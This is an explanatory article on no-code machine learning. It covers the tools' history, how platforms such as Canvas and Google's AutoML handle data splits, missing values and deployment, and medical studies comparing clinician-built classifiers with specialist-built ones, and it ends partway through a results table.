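# Machine learning without code: who benefits, and what goes wrong when classifiers are deployed without expertise

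## What no-code machine learning is and where its promise came from

No-code machine learning means training and using machine learning models without writing code. A no-code platform is software that lets a person do this through a graphical or chat interface. The builder, meaning the person who trains the model, either uploads examples and labels each with its category or describes the task to a chat assistant. The platform then produces a classifier, which is a model that assigns each new case, such as an image, a patient record or a text, to one of a fixed set of categories.

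Supporters say that these platforms open machine learning to clinicians, scientists, teachers and small organisations that have no programmer. Critics reply that builders still have to judge whether the model is valid, and that bad judgments harm the people it classifies. The developers of two programs from 1994 already held versions of both views.

### How a classifier learns

Holmes, Donkin and Witten, in *WEKA*, a 1994 paper on one of those two programs, illustrated their data format with four days from a golfer's records:

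| Outlook | Temperature | Humidity | Windy | Played golf? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 85 | 85 | no | no |
| sunny | 80 | 90 | yes | no |
| overcast | 83 | 78 | no | yes |
| rain | (missing) | 96 | no | yes |

Each row is an example, and the last column holds its label, the known answer. The golfer wants a classifier that takes the weather on a new day and returns "play" or "don't play".

One common method is to grow a decision tree. The program tries each column as a way of splitting the days into two groups and checks how mixed the groups are. Splitting on wind leaves one windy day without golf and three calm days, two with golf and one without, so the calm group is still mixed. Splitting on sunshine gives two sunny days, both without golf, and two other days, both with. Neither group is mixed, so the program stops and keeps the rule "no golf when it is sunny". With thousands of rows,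 it would keep splitting each group in the same way. Platforms for images usually train neural networks instead, which adjust a large set of internal numbers and produce no readable rule. The builder still supplies examples with answers for these too.

A rule to play golf in the rain and stay home in the sun would seem odd to any golfer, but it fits all four days in the table. So does a different rule, "no golf when humidity is between 80 and 95". The two rules give different answers for a sunny day with humidity of 70, and the table can't show which is better because both fit it perfectly.

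For this reason builders split their examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well it learned. A golfer with records of 100 days might let the program learn from 80 of them and then have it classify the other 20. If it gets 17 right, its accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is 85 per cent.

### From program code to menus, and from menus to a request

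In the early 1990s the golfer would have needed a programmer. Integral Solutions Limited, a British software company, had been selling this kind of analysis since 1989, forecasting television audiences and shop turnover. In *The Story of Clementine*, Khabaza (1999) recalls that those early projects were mostly coding. For each client, the analysts wrote routines to read, reshape and plot the data, pass it to the learning program and check the results. Only a small part of the effort went into the patterns themselves. Because the same routines kept recurring, Khabaza's colleague Colin Shearer turned them into reusable modules, each with an icon. In Clementine, which the company launched in June 1994, the golfer could connect an icon for the diary to an icon for a rule learner and read the result. Khabaza writes of the learning techniques that the user "need not know how the techniques work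 in order to use them".

In *Mining the data-lode* (Times Higher Education, 1994), Shearer described the aim as giving the benefits of machine learning to the "owners" of data, who were not technologists. The software, Clementine, inspected the data and chose a suitable configuration itself. Shearer imagined a user predicting which drug suits which patient. The learned rule is 94 per cent accurate and the neural network 91 per cent, and where the two agree, accuracy rises to 97 per cent. Shearer adds that the software might also reveal that the models consistently match one group, patients over 50 with high blood pressure and normal cholesterol, to the wrong drug. Even this early advertisement for the idea included models that were accurate overall but failed one group, a problem the imagined user finds by looking beyond the overall score.

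Weka was built for similar users at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, with government money, but its developers took a more cautious view of what those users needed. Holmes and colleagues designed it for domain experts, people with deep knowledge of the subject the data come from, who in their case were usually agricultural scientists. The user picked a data file from one menu and a learning method from another, looked at the resulting tree, changed the selection of columns and ran it again. The software hid the details of the algorithms but left the choice between them to users, whom the developers expected to know enough about machine learning to make it. One of the developers' data sets held 19,000 records of dairy cows with 705 columns each, from which they hoped to learn how farmers decide which cows to cull. From work on a very large data set, they learned that new columns computed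 from the old ones, such as a cow's difference from the average, often gave much better classifications, and that only people who understood the data could sensibly propose them.

The movement away from code was not steady. In a later account of the program, also titled *WEKA*, Frank, Hall and colleagues describe typed commands as the basic way to use it and the graphical interfaces as a convenience. But Clementine's approach of connected boxes lasted, and Orange, KNIME and RapidMiner all use it. In *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments*, Detjen, Finster and colleagues (2026) write that this approach makes the order of the steps visible and easy to inspect, but that a user can still connect the boxes into an unsuitable test.

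In 2003, Fails and Olsen of Brigham Young University took a different approach in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*. They presented Crayons, a program for training a classifier to find things in camera images. The user paints a few strokes over a hand to label it "skin" and a few over the desk to label it "background". The program trains a decision tree within seconds and colours the whole image to show its predictions. The user then paints corrections over the mistakes and repeats. Five people with brief training tried this on four tasks, painting until the classifier matched a careful hand-labelled version on 98 per cent of the pixels. Finding a laser spot took them 39 seconds on average and finding skin took five minutes and 20 seconds. Nobody needed more than seven minutes for any task. The researchers estimated that programming such a classifier by hand could take weeks or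 months.

The comparison is limited because the 98 per cent was measured on the same images the users had painted, which makes it a score on the training set. Fails and Olsen deliberately did not require the classifier to handle new situations by itself, because a user who sees a mistake can paint over it. That is reasonable while someone is watching the screen, but it gives less assurance once the classifier runs elsewhere. The intended users were interface designers already familiar with tools such as Visual Basic, and the finished classifier went into a Java program. Fails and Olsen called the general method "interactive machine learning" and described it in a companion paper, *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003).

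Weka users still had to choose an algorithm themselves. Software began to automate that choice in 2013 with Auto-WEKA, which searched through Weka's algorithms and their settings, and packages such as auto-sklearn and TPOT later automated it for Python users. Software that chooses and tunes a model by searching over many candidates is called automated machine learning, or AutoML. AutoML and no-code are separate ideas. In *Human-Centered AI Product Prototyping with No-Code AutoML*, Truss and Schmitt (2024) distinguish packages such as AutoKeras, which still require some code, from products that put the whole search behind a graphical interface.

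Companies sold those products as cloud services. Truss and Schmitt name DataRobot, founded in 2012, as an early leader, followed in 2017 and 2018 by H2O with Driverless AI and Google with Cloud AutoML, and later by Microsoft and Amazon. "Democratise" became the word for what the services did, though it had several meanings. Researchers had used the term earlier. *Power to the People*, by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), said that interactive methods could bring about "the democratization of applied machine learning". By the end of 2018 a vendor (a company or project that supplies such a tool) could write as if this had happened. DataRobot's *Gartner unveils their strategic technology trends for 2019* (2018) stated that "Data science becomes democratized". Dudley and Kristensson (2018) were less sure. In *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, they judged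 that the cloud services of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM still required familiarity with the techniques.

Google's Teachable Machine took simplicity furthest. It runs in a web browser and lets people with no knowledge of programming or machine learning train a simple classifier. Detjen and colleagues class it as an educational tool. Such tools help beginners build intuition but do not take them through a complete and sound experiment.

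By 2025 and 2026 the builder could skip the menus and boxes too. A golfer can paste the diary into a chat assistant and ask for a program that predicts whether tomorrow is a golfing day, and the assistant writes the code, which the golfer may not be able to read. In a press release for its own product, the data software vendor Dataiku (2026) says that code-generation tools produce work that most business teams lack the skills to review. The product, Cobuild, went on general sale in June 2026 and starts from a business problem stated in plain language. An AI agent finds the relevant data, designs the steps and generates the models. It then displays the result as connected boxes, like those that users drew themselves in Clementine 32 years earlier, for people to inspect, edit and approve.

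### The shortage of specialists and the "citizen data scientist"

The commercial case for no-code machine learning was that organisations short of specialists could try to get the same work from their existing staff. Deloitte's *Democratizing data science* cited a projection that the United States would be short of some 250,000 data scientists by 2024. *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile, 2023) also starts from the difficulty companies have in recruiting people with a deep understanding of machine learning.

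The research and advisory firm Gartner (2017) called these people citizen data scientists, meaning people who create predictive or similarly advanced models but whose main job lies outside statistics and analytics. Most organisations had too few data scientists, its research director Joao Tapadinhas said, "but they do have plenty of skilled information analysts" who could take on the role if they had the right tools. *A Multivocal Literature Review on the Benefits and Limitations* (2024) makes the strongest form of the argument, saying that AutoML lets such users see what machine learning is worth to them while "bypassing the costlier and riskier alternative of hiring professional data scientists". Hiring specialists is plausibly costlier, but calling it riskier considers only the risk to a budget, and critics are concerned about a different risk.

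A better argument than cost is that domain experts know the data and machine learning specialists do not. Amershi and colleagues describe machine learning practitioners who worked with biochemists to group protein structures. When the biochemists objected that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small, the practitioners adjusted their settings and arranged another meeting. The biochemists recognised mistakes they could not correct themselves, and had to explain them to practitioners who had not noticed them. The dairy data had suggested the same problem. Letting the biochemists use the tool themselves removes the meetings, and there is some evidence that this approach helps. Dudley and Kristensson describe a system that learns from medical reviewers, as they screen published papers, which of the remaining papers are irrelevant. In pilot tests it cut the reviewers'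 workload by about 40 per cent.

*Why Data Science Must (And Will) Be Automated* (2017), published by TDWI, a training and research organisation for data professionals, supported the idea but argued that citizen data scientists would become useful and widespread only after software had radically simplified the hardest parts of the job. It listed finding and preparing statistically viable data first, followed by algorithms and training.

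Forecasts came before that condition was met. In January 2017 Gartner predicted that citizen data scientists would produce more advanced analysis than data scientists by 2019, and that software would automate more than 40 per cent of data science tasks by 2020. A year later Gartner (2018) made a similar prediction, also for 2019, about a broader group, business users with self-service tools. In October 2019 Gartner (2019) repeated the claim about citizen data scientists but moved the date to 2020. Nobody appears to have published a count that would show whether it came true, and "advanced analysis" would be hard to count.

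Only the specialists can be counted, and demand for them has held up. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of data scientist jobs at 245,900 in 2024 and projects growth of 34 per cent by 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations. This suggests that the tools have not replaced data scientists, but it does not refute the forecast, since both groups could have grown and Gartner itself expected every advanced project to still need one or two data scientists. Interviews provide only limited evidence of who uses the tools. *Fits and Starts* (2021) examines 29 people's experience with AutoML. One of them resembled a citizen data scientist, but the researchers had set out to recruit data scientists, analysts doing similar work and their managers, so the figure does not measure uptake. Calefato and colleagues, who tested 12 AutoML tools and also surveyed and interviewed users, found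 that the tools did not support all stages of the work, or all members of a team, equally well.

### Whether programming was the main barrier

Advocates of no-code tools assume that having to code kept people out of machine learning. Khabaza's recollections partly support this, since coding took most of the effort in those early projects. But the analysts at Integral Solutions already knew what they wanted to do with the data, so having to code only slowed them down.

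Programmers with no training in machine learning could already write code, so their obstacle was a lack of knowledge about machine learning. Fails and Olsen built Crayons because most programmers avoided the classifier part of a camera-based program. When DataRobot celebrated democratised data science in 2018, its example was software engineers who no longer had to rely on data scientists. The vendors' full claim is that software can now supply the knowledge of machine learning as well as the code.

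How far software can replace expertise depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Software can search for a good algorithm, but the Weka team thought this was the smaller part of the problem. Holmes and colleagues wrote that a suitable algorithm may well exist for a domain expert's data, but that applying it directly was unlikely to give a meaningful result. A year later, Garner, Cunningham and colleagues (1995) reported from their agricultural projects in *Machine learning in practice* that success takes "much more than merely executing a learning algorithm on some data". Three decades later, Detjen and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing what a sound experiment should contain and knowing how to carry it out in a particular tool. They also compared a visual no-code environment with Google Colab, where users write code in a notebook. Participants enjoyed the visual version more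 but did not report a significantly lower workload. With only 18 participants across two studies, most of them technically trained, the studies provide little evidence about nurses or teachers, who may well give up when faced with a page of code.

Suppose the golfer kept the diary only in summer. A chat assistant will now turn it into a classifier on request, without any programming. Supporters can fairly say that the golfer is best placed to notice the missing seasons, because the golfer knows when the diary was kept. Critics doubt that someone without training would recognize the gap as a problem, and if they are right, programming was never the main barrier.

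## What the platform decides and what it leaves to the user

A no-code platform replaces a programmer's decisions with defaults, and a builder who never opens a settings menu accepts all of them. For example, suppose a clinic manager uses one to predict which patients will miss their appointments, starting with a spreadsheet of 2,000 past appointments. Six columns give the date, the clinic site, the patient's age, the distance from home, the number of earlier no-shows and whether staff sent a reminder. A seventh holds the label, "no-show" or "attended".

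The manager could use SageMaker Canvas, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, or Google's AutoML service. Google long called its service Vertex AI and now includes it in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Both products let a builder complete the whole session through menus.

### Upload, column types and missing values

Both vendors publish a minimum number of rows for the file. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to tabular data*, a classifier needs at least 50 rows for each input column, so the clinic needs at least 300. AWS's *How custom models work* gives a minimum of 250 rows for a standard build, which takes 2 to 4 hours, and 500 rows for a quick build with two categories, which takes 2 to 20 minutes.

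The manager then picks the target column, which the model will learn to predict. This is the only step with no default. Canvas warns the manager if the column has many blanks, as AWS shows with a column that is more than 90 per cent empty, but the warning does not cover wrong values.

Next, the software works out from the values what kind of data each column holds. If the spreadsheet numbers the clinic sites 1, 2 and 3, the software may treat them as quantities, as if site 3 were three times site 1. Google's platform shows its guess for every column and lets the manager correct it, and Google advises checking each one. In Canvas the manager can switch a column between numbers, text and dates, but AWS's *Prepare data for model building* notes that users cannot change the associated "feature type", such as binary or categorical. Canvas also guesses whether the task is to predict a category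 or a number. Course notes from the training company KodeKloud warn that this guess can be wrong when the file contains time-related columns, but the manager can correct it under "Configure model".

Other conversions are easier to overlook. Google Cloud's *Data types and transformations* explains that the platform treats two spellings of the same word as two categories and merges every category with fewer than five rows into one called "unknown". The platform would put a new clinic site with four appointments in that category.

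The defaults differ considerably between products, for example in how they handle blank cells. Suppose the distance is blank for 150 appointments because those patients have no fixed address.

- Canvas fills each blank with an estimate from the rest of the data. The manager can switch this to the column's mean, its median or a chosen value.
- Google's platform leaves a blank number blank and gives the model an extra yes-or-no column recording that it was missing.
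- Qlik Predict, from the analytics vendor Qlik, fills blank numbers with the column's mean and drops any column that is more than half empty, according to Qlik's *Imputation of nulls*.

With Google's default, the model could learn that patients without an address miss more appointments, while the other two make those patients look as if they live at an ordinary distance. Neither treatment is always right. An estimate would be sensible if a receptionist forgot to fill in the form, but the manager has to know why the blanks are there.

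### Dividing the data

A platform that compares many models needs a third set of examples, called the validation set, besides the training and test sets. It uses the validation set to pick the best model and saves the test set for a final measurement. If it used the same examples for both, the final score would tend to be too high, because the chosen model may have done well on those examples partly by chance.

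By default, Google's platform randomly assigns 80 per cent of rows to training, 10 per cent to validation and 10 per cent to testing. Google Cloud's *Train a classification or regression model* lists this setting under "Advanced options", which the manager need not open. The manager could use these options to split the rows by date instead, so that the newest appointments form the test set, or to assign each row by hand.

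Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data* recommends the random split only for data that do not change over time, have fairly balanced categories and resemble the data the model will be used on. The clinic's file probably does not meet the first two conditions. A random split can also put the same patient's visits in both the training and test sets, which may inflate the score.

The platform does not keep the proportion of each category equal across the three sets either. A smaller file of 500 appointments with only ten no-shows would satisfy Google's minimum, yet there is about a one in three chance that the 50-row test set would contain none of them. The clinic would then learn nothing from the test about the cases it cares about. Training again on the same file would not help, because the platform would produce the same split.

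By default, Canvas uses 80 per cent of the data for training and 20 per cent for validation, and the manager can change the ratio in the advanced settings. AWS's *Advanced model building configurations* describes using the validation data to check the accuracy of candidate models and does not mention a third portion of the data. A careful builder would therefore hold back some appointments from the upload and test the finished model on them.

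After the test, Google's platform also trains a new classifier on all the rows, including the test set. The manager publishes this classifier, not the one that was scored. More data usually help, so the published classifier is probably at least as good, but no unused rows remain to confirm this.

### Searching for a model

The software now has to choose an algorithm, A, such as decision trees or neural networks, and its settings, λ, such as how many questions a tree may ask in a row. For each combination it trains a model on one part of the data and measures the loss, L, on another. Loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, and the simplest version is the share of cases the model gets wrong. One division of the data may happen to suit one candidate, so the software can repeat the measurement over K divisions and average the results. The search problem is then:

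> (A\*, λ\*) = arg min over A and λ of (1/K) Σ L(A, λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, K

Here Tᵢ is the training part of division i and Vᵢ is its validation part. "Arg min" means the choice that makes the average loss smallest, and A\* and λ\* are the winning algorithm and settings. With three invented candidates and K = 3, the calculation might look like this:

| Candidate | Loss, division 1 | Loss, division 2 | Loss, division 3 | Average loss |
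|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, up to 3 questions in a row | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tree, up to 12 questions in a row | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Neural network | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The two trees use the same algorithm with different settings. The larger tree does best on the first division and would have won if the software had stopped there. Over three divisions it has the worst average, and the neural network wins.

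Google describes a single validation set, which corresponds to K = 1. Qlik Predict uses five-fold cross-validation (K = 5), according to Qlik's *Automatic data preparation and transformation*. It splits the training data into five parts and validates on each part once.

No platform can try every combination of algorithms and settings, so each one limits the search. For files of up to 100 megabytes, such as the clinic's, Canvas runs 5 to 10 trials and combines the resulting models into one. For larger files it runs up to 100 trials by default, and the manager can raise the limit to 250. On Google's platform, the manager sets a maximum number of training hours, and Google suggests one to three for a file the size of the clinic's.

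The manager can also leave the choice of loss to the software. A 2024 Google Cloud reference page lists the area under the ROC curve as the default measure for two categories. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen no-show a higher score than a randomly chosen kept appointment. Canvas also picks a measure if the manager does not, and both products let the manager change it in the advanced settings. The search finds the candidate that does best on that measure among those it tried, but a different measure may matter to the clinic.

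### Why a few hundred pictures can be enough

Training a neural network to recognise images from scratch takes far more pictures than most builders have. Transfer learning avoids this by starting from a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, often more than a million. Its early layers respond to edges and colours, and its later layers to textures and shapes. These features also help distinguish skin lesions or bird species, even if the original photographs contained neither.

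The software removes the last layer, which assigned the original categories, and runs the builder's pictures through the remaining layers. These turn each picture into a list of numbers describing what the network detected. The software then trains a new last layer to turn those numbers into the builder's categories. MobileNetV2, a small network that Google researchers published in 2018, has about 3.5 million adjustable numbers in total and describes each picture with 1,280 numbers. For two categories, training the new last layer sets only 2,562 numbers (1,280 plus one extra for each category). Some systems then adjust the earlier layers slightly too.

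AWS accepts as few as 50 images for a standard build in Canvas. Transfer learning reduces the number of images needed for training, but not the number needed for a reliable test. According to Google Cloud's *About data splits for AutoML models*, the default split for images is again 80, 10 and 10 per cent. With 300 images, that leaves 30 for testing, so each mistake changes the measured accuracy by more than three percentage points.

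### The results page and the publish button

When the build is finished, the Overview tab in Canvas shows the accuracy and the "column impact", the percentage weight each column has in the predictions, according to AWS's *Evaluate your model's performance*. If one column accounted for 90 per cent, that could point to a problem, and the manager should ask whether staff filled it in only after the appointment.

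AWS puts the confusion matrix, a table that counts correct and incorrect predictions for each category, on a separate tab under "Advanced metrics", according to *Use advanced metrics in your analyses*. A manager who reads only the first tab would see the overall accuracy but not how many no-shows the model missed. The manager can also open a ranking of the other candidate models and replace the model the platform chose with one of them, according to AWS's *View model candidates in the model leaderboard*. Google tells builders in its documentation to set the threshold, the score above which the system reports a case as positive, to suit their purpose.

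Publishing makes the classifier available to other software, such as the clinic's booking system. In Canvas, the manager clicks "Deploy", enters a name and accepts or changes the suggested type and number of computers. AWS's *Deploy your models to an endpoint* lists no step requiring anyone to confirm that the model is good enough. Users can publish by default, though an administrator can withhold permission. Google also leaves the decision to the builder, advising people to use the model when they are satisfied with its performance.

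Someone also has to monitor the model after it is published. AWS sold separate tools for this, including Model Monitor, which checks deployed models for changes in their data and performance, and Clarify, which checks for bias and helps explain predictions. Both closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but Canvas was unaffected, according to Classmethod's *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026). A clinic that starts using Canvas now would have to arrange monitoring another way.

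### What users still did by hand in 2020

Before agents could write code reliably, AutoML tools mainly automated the search for a model. For *Whither AutoML?*, Xin, Wu and colleagues (2021) interviewed 16 people between October 2019 and March 2020 about AutoML tools they had used at work, for tasks such as detecting fraud and predicting how patients respond to drugs. On average, participants spent about half their time preparing data, and they did about 80 per cent of the preparation tasks by hand.

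Some of this work was tedious reformatting to suit the tool, but other tasks called for judgment. Four participants said that the right way to fill a gap in the data depended on the context. Two labelled their own examples because it gave them a feel for the data. One structured the data by hand to keep out columns that gave away the answer, explaining that the tool detected such a column only if it matched the answer almost perfectly.

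The automated search saved a great deal of work. One participant examined 50 models in the time a colleague's team had needed for two or three. Another summed up the benefit of AutoML: "It doesn't do what humans cannot do. It is just faster." Still, several participants built models by hand to check the automatic ones, and six went back to manual work for projects where mistakes would be serious. One gave up on a tool after it reported 94 per cent accuracy and the participant's own test showed far lower accuracy.

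The interviewees were more experienced than typical no-code users. They averaged ten years of programming and five of machine learning, and only two had no formal training in machine learning. The interviews therefore show what experienced people thought worth checking, which may differ from what a clinic manager would check. Xin and colleagues concluded that full automation was infeasible and that designers should aim for a partnership between the tool and its user. They were judging the tools of 2020, and software has since taken over much of the reformatting.

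### Connected boxes, full automation and agents

No-code tools follow three designs, which differ mainly in where the builder can find the decisions.

In a visual workflow such as Orange or KNIME, the user has to place a box that splits the data and connect it to the box that trains the model. This takes longer and requires some idea of what the steps are for, but a colleague can open the workflow later and see that the split was random.

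Canvas and Google's platform are fully automated. The builder supplies the file and the target, and the software does the rest unless the builder intervenes. This helps a manager who has never heard of data splits, as long as the default split suits the data. If it doesn't, the manager may never learn that there was a choice. The vendor documents the defaults, though, so a specialist could still work out later how the software processed the clinic's file.

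A chat assistant or agent writes and runs code that the user doesn't see. At the end of 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Preparing the clinic's spreadsheet, comparing several models and making the best one available through a simple web page is well within their abilities. An agent can also do things that are awkward to do through the menus, such as merging two spellings of the same site, keeping all of a patient's visits together in either the training or the test data, or reading a separate document that explains the columns.

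The disadvantage is that the agent's decisions are hidden in its code. No manual lists them in advance, and a slightly reworded request may change how the agent splits the data or fills in missing values. The manager can ask the agent which choices it made and why, and get an answer in plain language, but this helps only if the manager knows what to ask. Only tests with beginners can show whether agents prevent their mistakes in practice.

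Products increasingly mix the designs. Canvas has both a plain-language interface for preparing data and more than 300 ready-made operations. Dataiku's Cobuild shows an agent's work as connected boxes that the manager can inspect, although each box may still contain a choice that needs explaining.

### Decisions that the data file cannot settle

Two clinics could upload identical spreadsheets and need different classifiers. Software that receives only the spreadsheet cannot distinguish the clinics, however capable it is. At least four decisions depend on facts that are not in the spreadsheet.

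One decision the platform leaves to the user is what to predict. One clinic may want to know which patients will miss their appointments so it can offer the slots to others. Another may want to know which patients to phone. A no-show classifier suits the first clinic but could mislead the second, because the patients most likely to stay away may do so whether or not anybody calls. The second clinic needs to predict how much a call would change each patient's chance of attending.

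The labels may also be wrong. For example, the receptionist at one site may enter "no-show" for patients who rang an hour beforehand to cancel. Software can flag a label that looks odd beside similar rows, but a consistent habit looks like a real pattern, and the model will predict too many missed appointments at that site. To find the error, somebody has to ask the receptionist how they record late cancellations.

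Different errors can also have different costs. Suppose one model misses 10 no-shows and wrongly flags 30 patients who would have attended, while another misses 25 and wrongly flags 5. A search that minimizes the number of mistakes will choose the second model, which makes 30 rather than 40. But if an unexpected empty slot costs the clinic five times as much as an unnecessary phone call, the first model's errors cost 80 units (10 × 5 + 30) and the second's cost 130 (25 × 5 + 5). A clinic that double-books the flagged slots might prefer the second model, because each wrong flag leaves two patients waiting for one doctor. An agent can do this arithmetic once somebody has supplied the costs.

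Finally, the builder has to know where the clinic will use the model. If the manager plans to use it at a new rural site, a test on appointments from the existing city sites is a poor guide to how well it will work there. For a retailer that wants predictions for stores not in its data, Google's documentation recommends putting different stores in the training, validation and test sets. The default split does not do this, so the builder has to know about the plan and request such a split. Google also asks whether a model trained only on a retailer's winter purchases could predict what customers will buy in summer. The golfer with the summer diary has the reverse problem. An agent that sees the dates could point out the missing months, but only the golfer knows whether the classifier will have to work in January.

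## How well classifiers built without code perform

Most published tests of no-code classifiers come from medicine, where training neural networks on a no-code platform is called code-free deep learning. The studies usually compare models that clinicians build this way with models coded by specialists. The clinicians' models often perform as well when the test images come from the same source as the training images. Fewer studies include external validation, which tests the finished model on data from a different place, time or population, and those results vary widely.

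Most of the studies report sensitivity (or recall), the share of positive cases that the model finds, and positive predictive value (or precision), the share of flagged cases that are positive. Many also report average precision, which combines the two across all thresholds into one number that is 1 for a perfect model.

### Two physicians and five sets of images

*Automated deep learning design for medical image classification by health-care professionals* (Faes, Wagner and colleagues, 2019) reports an early trial that later studies often cite. Two physicians with no experience of deep learning trained classifiers on Google's Cloud AutoML, after spending ten hours teaching themselves the basics of programming, according to Health Imaging's *Non-experts can create AI to classify radiology images*. They used five public image collections: photographs of the retina, cross-sectional retinal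 scans, skin lesions, chest X-rays of children, and chest X-rays of adults.

| Test | Sensitivity | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories, images from the same collection | 73.3–97.0% | 0.87–1.00 |
| Several categories, images from the same collection | 38–100% | 0.57–1.00 |
| Skin lesions from a different collection | 49% | 0.47 |

The last row shows the study's only external validation. The skin model was trained on one public collection and tested on another, the Edinburgh Dermofit Library. It missed about half of the positive cases, and nearly half of its positive calls were wrong (a positive predictive value of 52 per cent). Outside images can differ from the training images in camera, patients and mix of conditions, and any of these differences can lower a score.

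Faes and colleagues judged all their models comparable to the best specialist ones, except one that assigned several labels to adult chest X-rays. They compared their scores with other teams' published results, so the models may not have been tested on the same images. The preprint, *Feasibility of Automated Deep Learning Design for Medical Image Classification*, gives the same figures, but its conclusion is more hopeful. The published abstract adds that the models match expert ones only on more elementary tasks. The preprint's title also describes the builders as having "limited" coding experience, which the journal version changed to "no" coding experience.

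In an editorial accompanying the paper, Tom Pollard of MIT and colleagues shared the optimism "cautiously," Health Imaging reports, but warned that people who use these methods without in-depth knowledge can get wrong results that harm patients.

### Differences between platforms

The two physicians used only one platform. Korot, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Code-free deep learning for multi-modality medical image classification*, compared six on four sets of medical images. They scored each model with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

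> F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only when both are high. The average scores, out of 100, were:

| Platform | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 93.9 |
| Google | 92.0 |
| MedicMind | 90.7 |
| Microsoft | 88.6 |
| Clarifai | 74.2 |
| Apple | 72.0 |

The 22-point gap between first and last is larger than most gaps between clinicians and specialists in the studies below. Apple's scores also varied most from one set of images to another. A clinician who picked a low-scoring product in 2021 could have concluded that no-code tools in general perform poorly.

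Vendors have changed their software since then, but Amazon also came first in a smaller comparison, *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema* (Shenoy, Samra and colleagues, 2026). Papilledema is swelling of the optic disc caused by raised pressure in the skull. Doctors who mistake a look-alike condition for it may order an unnecessary lumbar puncture. A clinical team with little experience of machine learning code used images from 289 patients to train models to distinguish papilledema from the look-alike and from normal eyes. The F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.81 for Amazon, 0.73 for Google and 0.72 for Medic Mind.

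On a second task, telling severe papilledema from milder cases, Amazon's and Medic Mind's models both had an F1 score of 0.79 but made opposite mistakes. Amazon's model had a recall of 92 per cent and a precision of 69 per cent. Medic Mind's had perfect precision but a recall of only 65 per cent, because it called many severe cases mild. A hospital worried about missing severe cases would have good reason to prefer Amazon's model.

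The team chose these three platforms because they allowed it to keep all of a patient's images together in either the training set or the test set. Training the models took no code, but the team used a Python package to convert its image files and its own script to calculate the scores.

### A trainee and a specialist with the same scans

*Comparing code-free deep learning models to expert-designed models for detecting retinal diseases* (Touma, Ait Hammou and colleagues, 2024) makes a fair comparison by using the same data for both approaches. At a hospital in Montreal, an ophthalmology trainee with no coding experience and a postdoctoral researcher in AI separately built models from 1,173 retinal scans, and both sets of models were tested on the same held-back scans. The models had to recognise a healthy retina and four diseases, either from a five-second video of the scan or from a single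 image.

The trainee used Google's platform and could not fine-tune anything. The researcher tried ten designs for the videos alone. After 30 days the researcher also saw the trainee's scores and could use any technique to beat them.

On the videos, the researcher's best model had an accuracy of 96.7 per cent and the trainee's 94.1 per cent, a difference of about three videos in a test set of 118. The trainee's model had the higher average precision, 0.984 against 0.910. On single images, both models had precision and recall of 96.6 per cent.

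This is good evidence that the platform can replace the specialist's work of choosing and tuning a model, at least for clear scans from one hospital and one type of machine. It is weaker evidence about what beginners can do, because the trainee had already published a study using a no-code tool, and an experienced retinal surgeon had labelled every scan with access to the patients' records. Touma and colleagues conclude that clinicians and AI experts need to work closely together to produce useful clinical tools.

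*Code-free automated machine learning for OCT-based classification of vitreoretinal interface diseases* (Ferro Desideri, Bernardi and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar comparison that Durmaz Engin and colleagues made in 2025. The AutoML model did very well on healthy retinas and on holes that go right through the retina, but its recall was lower for two conditions that look alike on a scan.

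Chat assistants have been tested in a comparable way on patient records instead of images. In *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models* (2026), Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues predicted which of 2,604 elderly patients at an Israeli hospital would die within a year of a hip fracture. They tuned ten kinds of model by hand. They also gave a structured prompt to ChatGPT-o3, an older OpenAI model, and ran the code it wrote unchanged. The best hand-tuned model had an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.846 and the assistant's had 0.844, where 1 would mean ranking every patient who died within the year as higher risk than every patient who survived.

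The near tie is less impressive because logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, reached 0.838 on the same patients, which suggests that modelling skill could make little difference on these data. The team, which included researchers in mathematics and computing, had also written the prompt to reproduce an analysis it had already worked out, whereas a ward doctor would have had to know what to ask for.

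### Tests at other hospitals

Wagner, Liefers and colleagues (2023), in *Development and international validation of custom-engineered and code-free deep-learning models*, compared the two kinds of model on retinopathy of prematurity, a leading cause of childhood blindness. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the blood vessels of the retina become abnormally wide and twisted, and for a milder stage called pre-plus. The team trained one model of each kind on 6,141 retinal images of premature babies in London, then tested both on 338 images from the United States, Brazil and Egypt.

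| Test | Custom model (AUC) | Code-free model (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| London images: healthy or not | 0.986 | 0.989 |
| Foreign images, same type of camera: healthy or not | 0.975–1.000 | 0.969–0.995 |
| US images: pre-plus or not | 0.942 | 0.808 |
| Images from a different type of camera | 0.891 | 0.865 |

The code-free model generalised as well as the custom one when separating healthy eyes from diseased ones. It was significantly worse at detecting pre-plus disease in the American images (p = 0.007). Wagner and colleagues suggest that code-free models may generalise less well to the rarer categories. Both models performed worse on images from the unfamiliar camera.

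Gong, Bang and colleagues (2022) ran a larger outside test in South Korea, described in *No-Code Platform-Based Deep-Learning Models for Prediction of Colorectal Polyp Histology*. They trained models on 3,828 colonoscopy images using three no-code tools. Each model sorted bowel growths into four categories: advanced cancer, early cancer or its immediate precursor, a benign tumour called an adenoma, or none of these. The team then tested the models on 3,818 new images from four hospitals.

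| Tool | Accuracy, internal test | Accuracy at the four hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-T | 75.3% | 73.0–80.2% |
| VLAD | 64.6% | 65.3–73.6% |
| Apple's Create ML | 66.8% | 49.9–72.7% |

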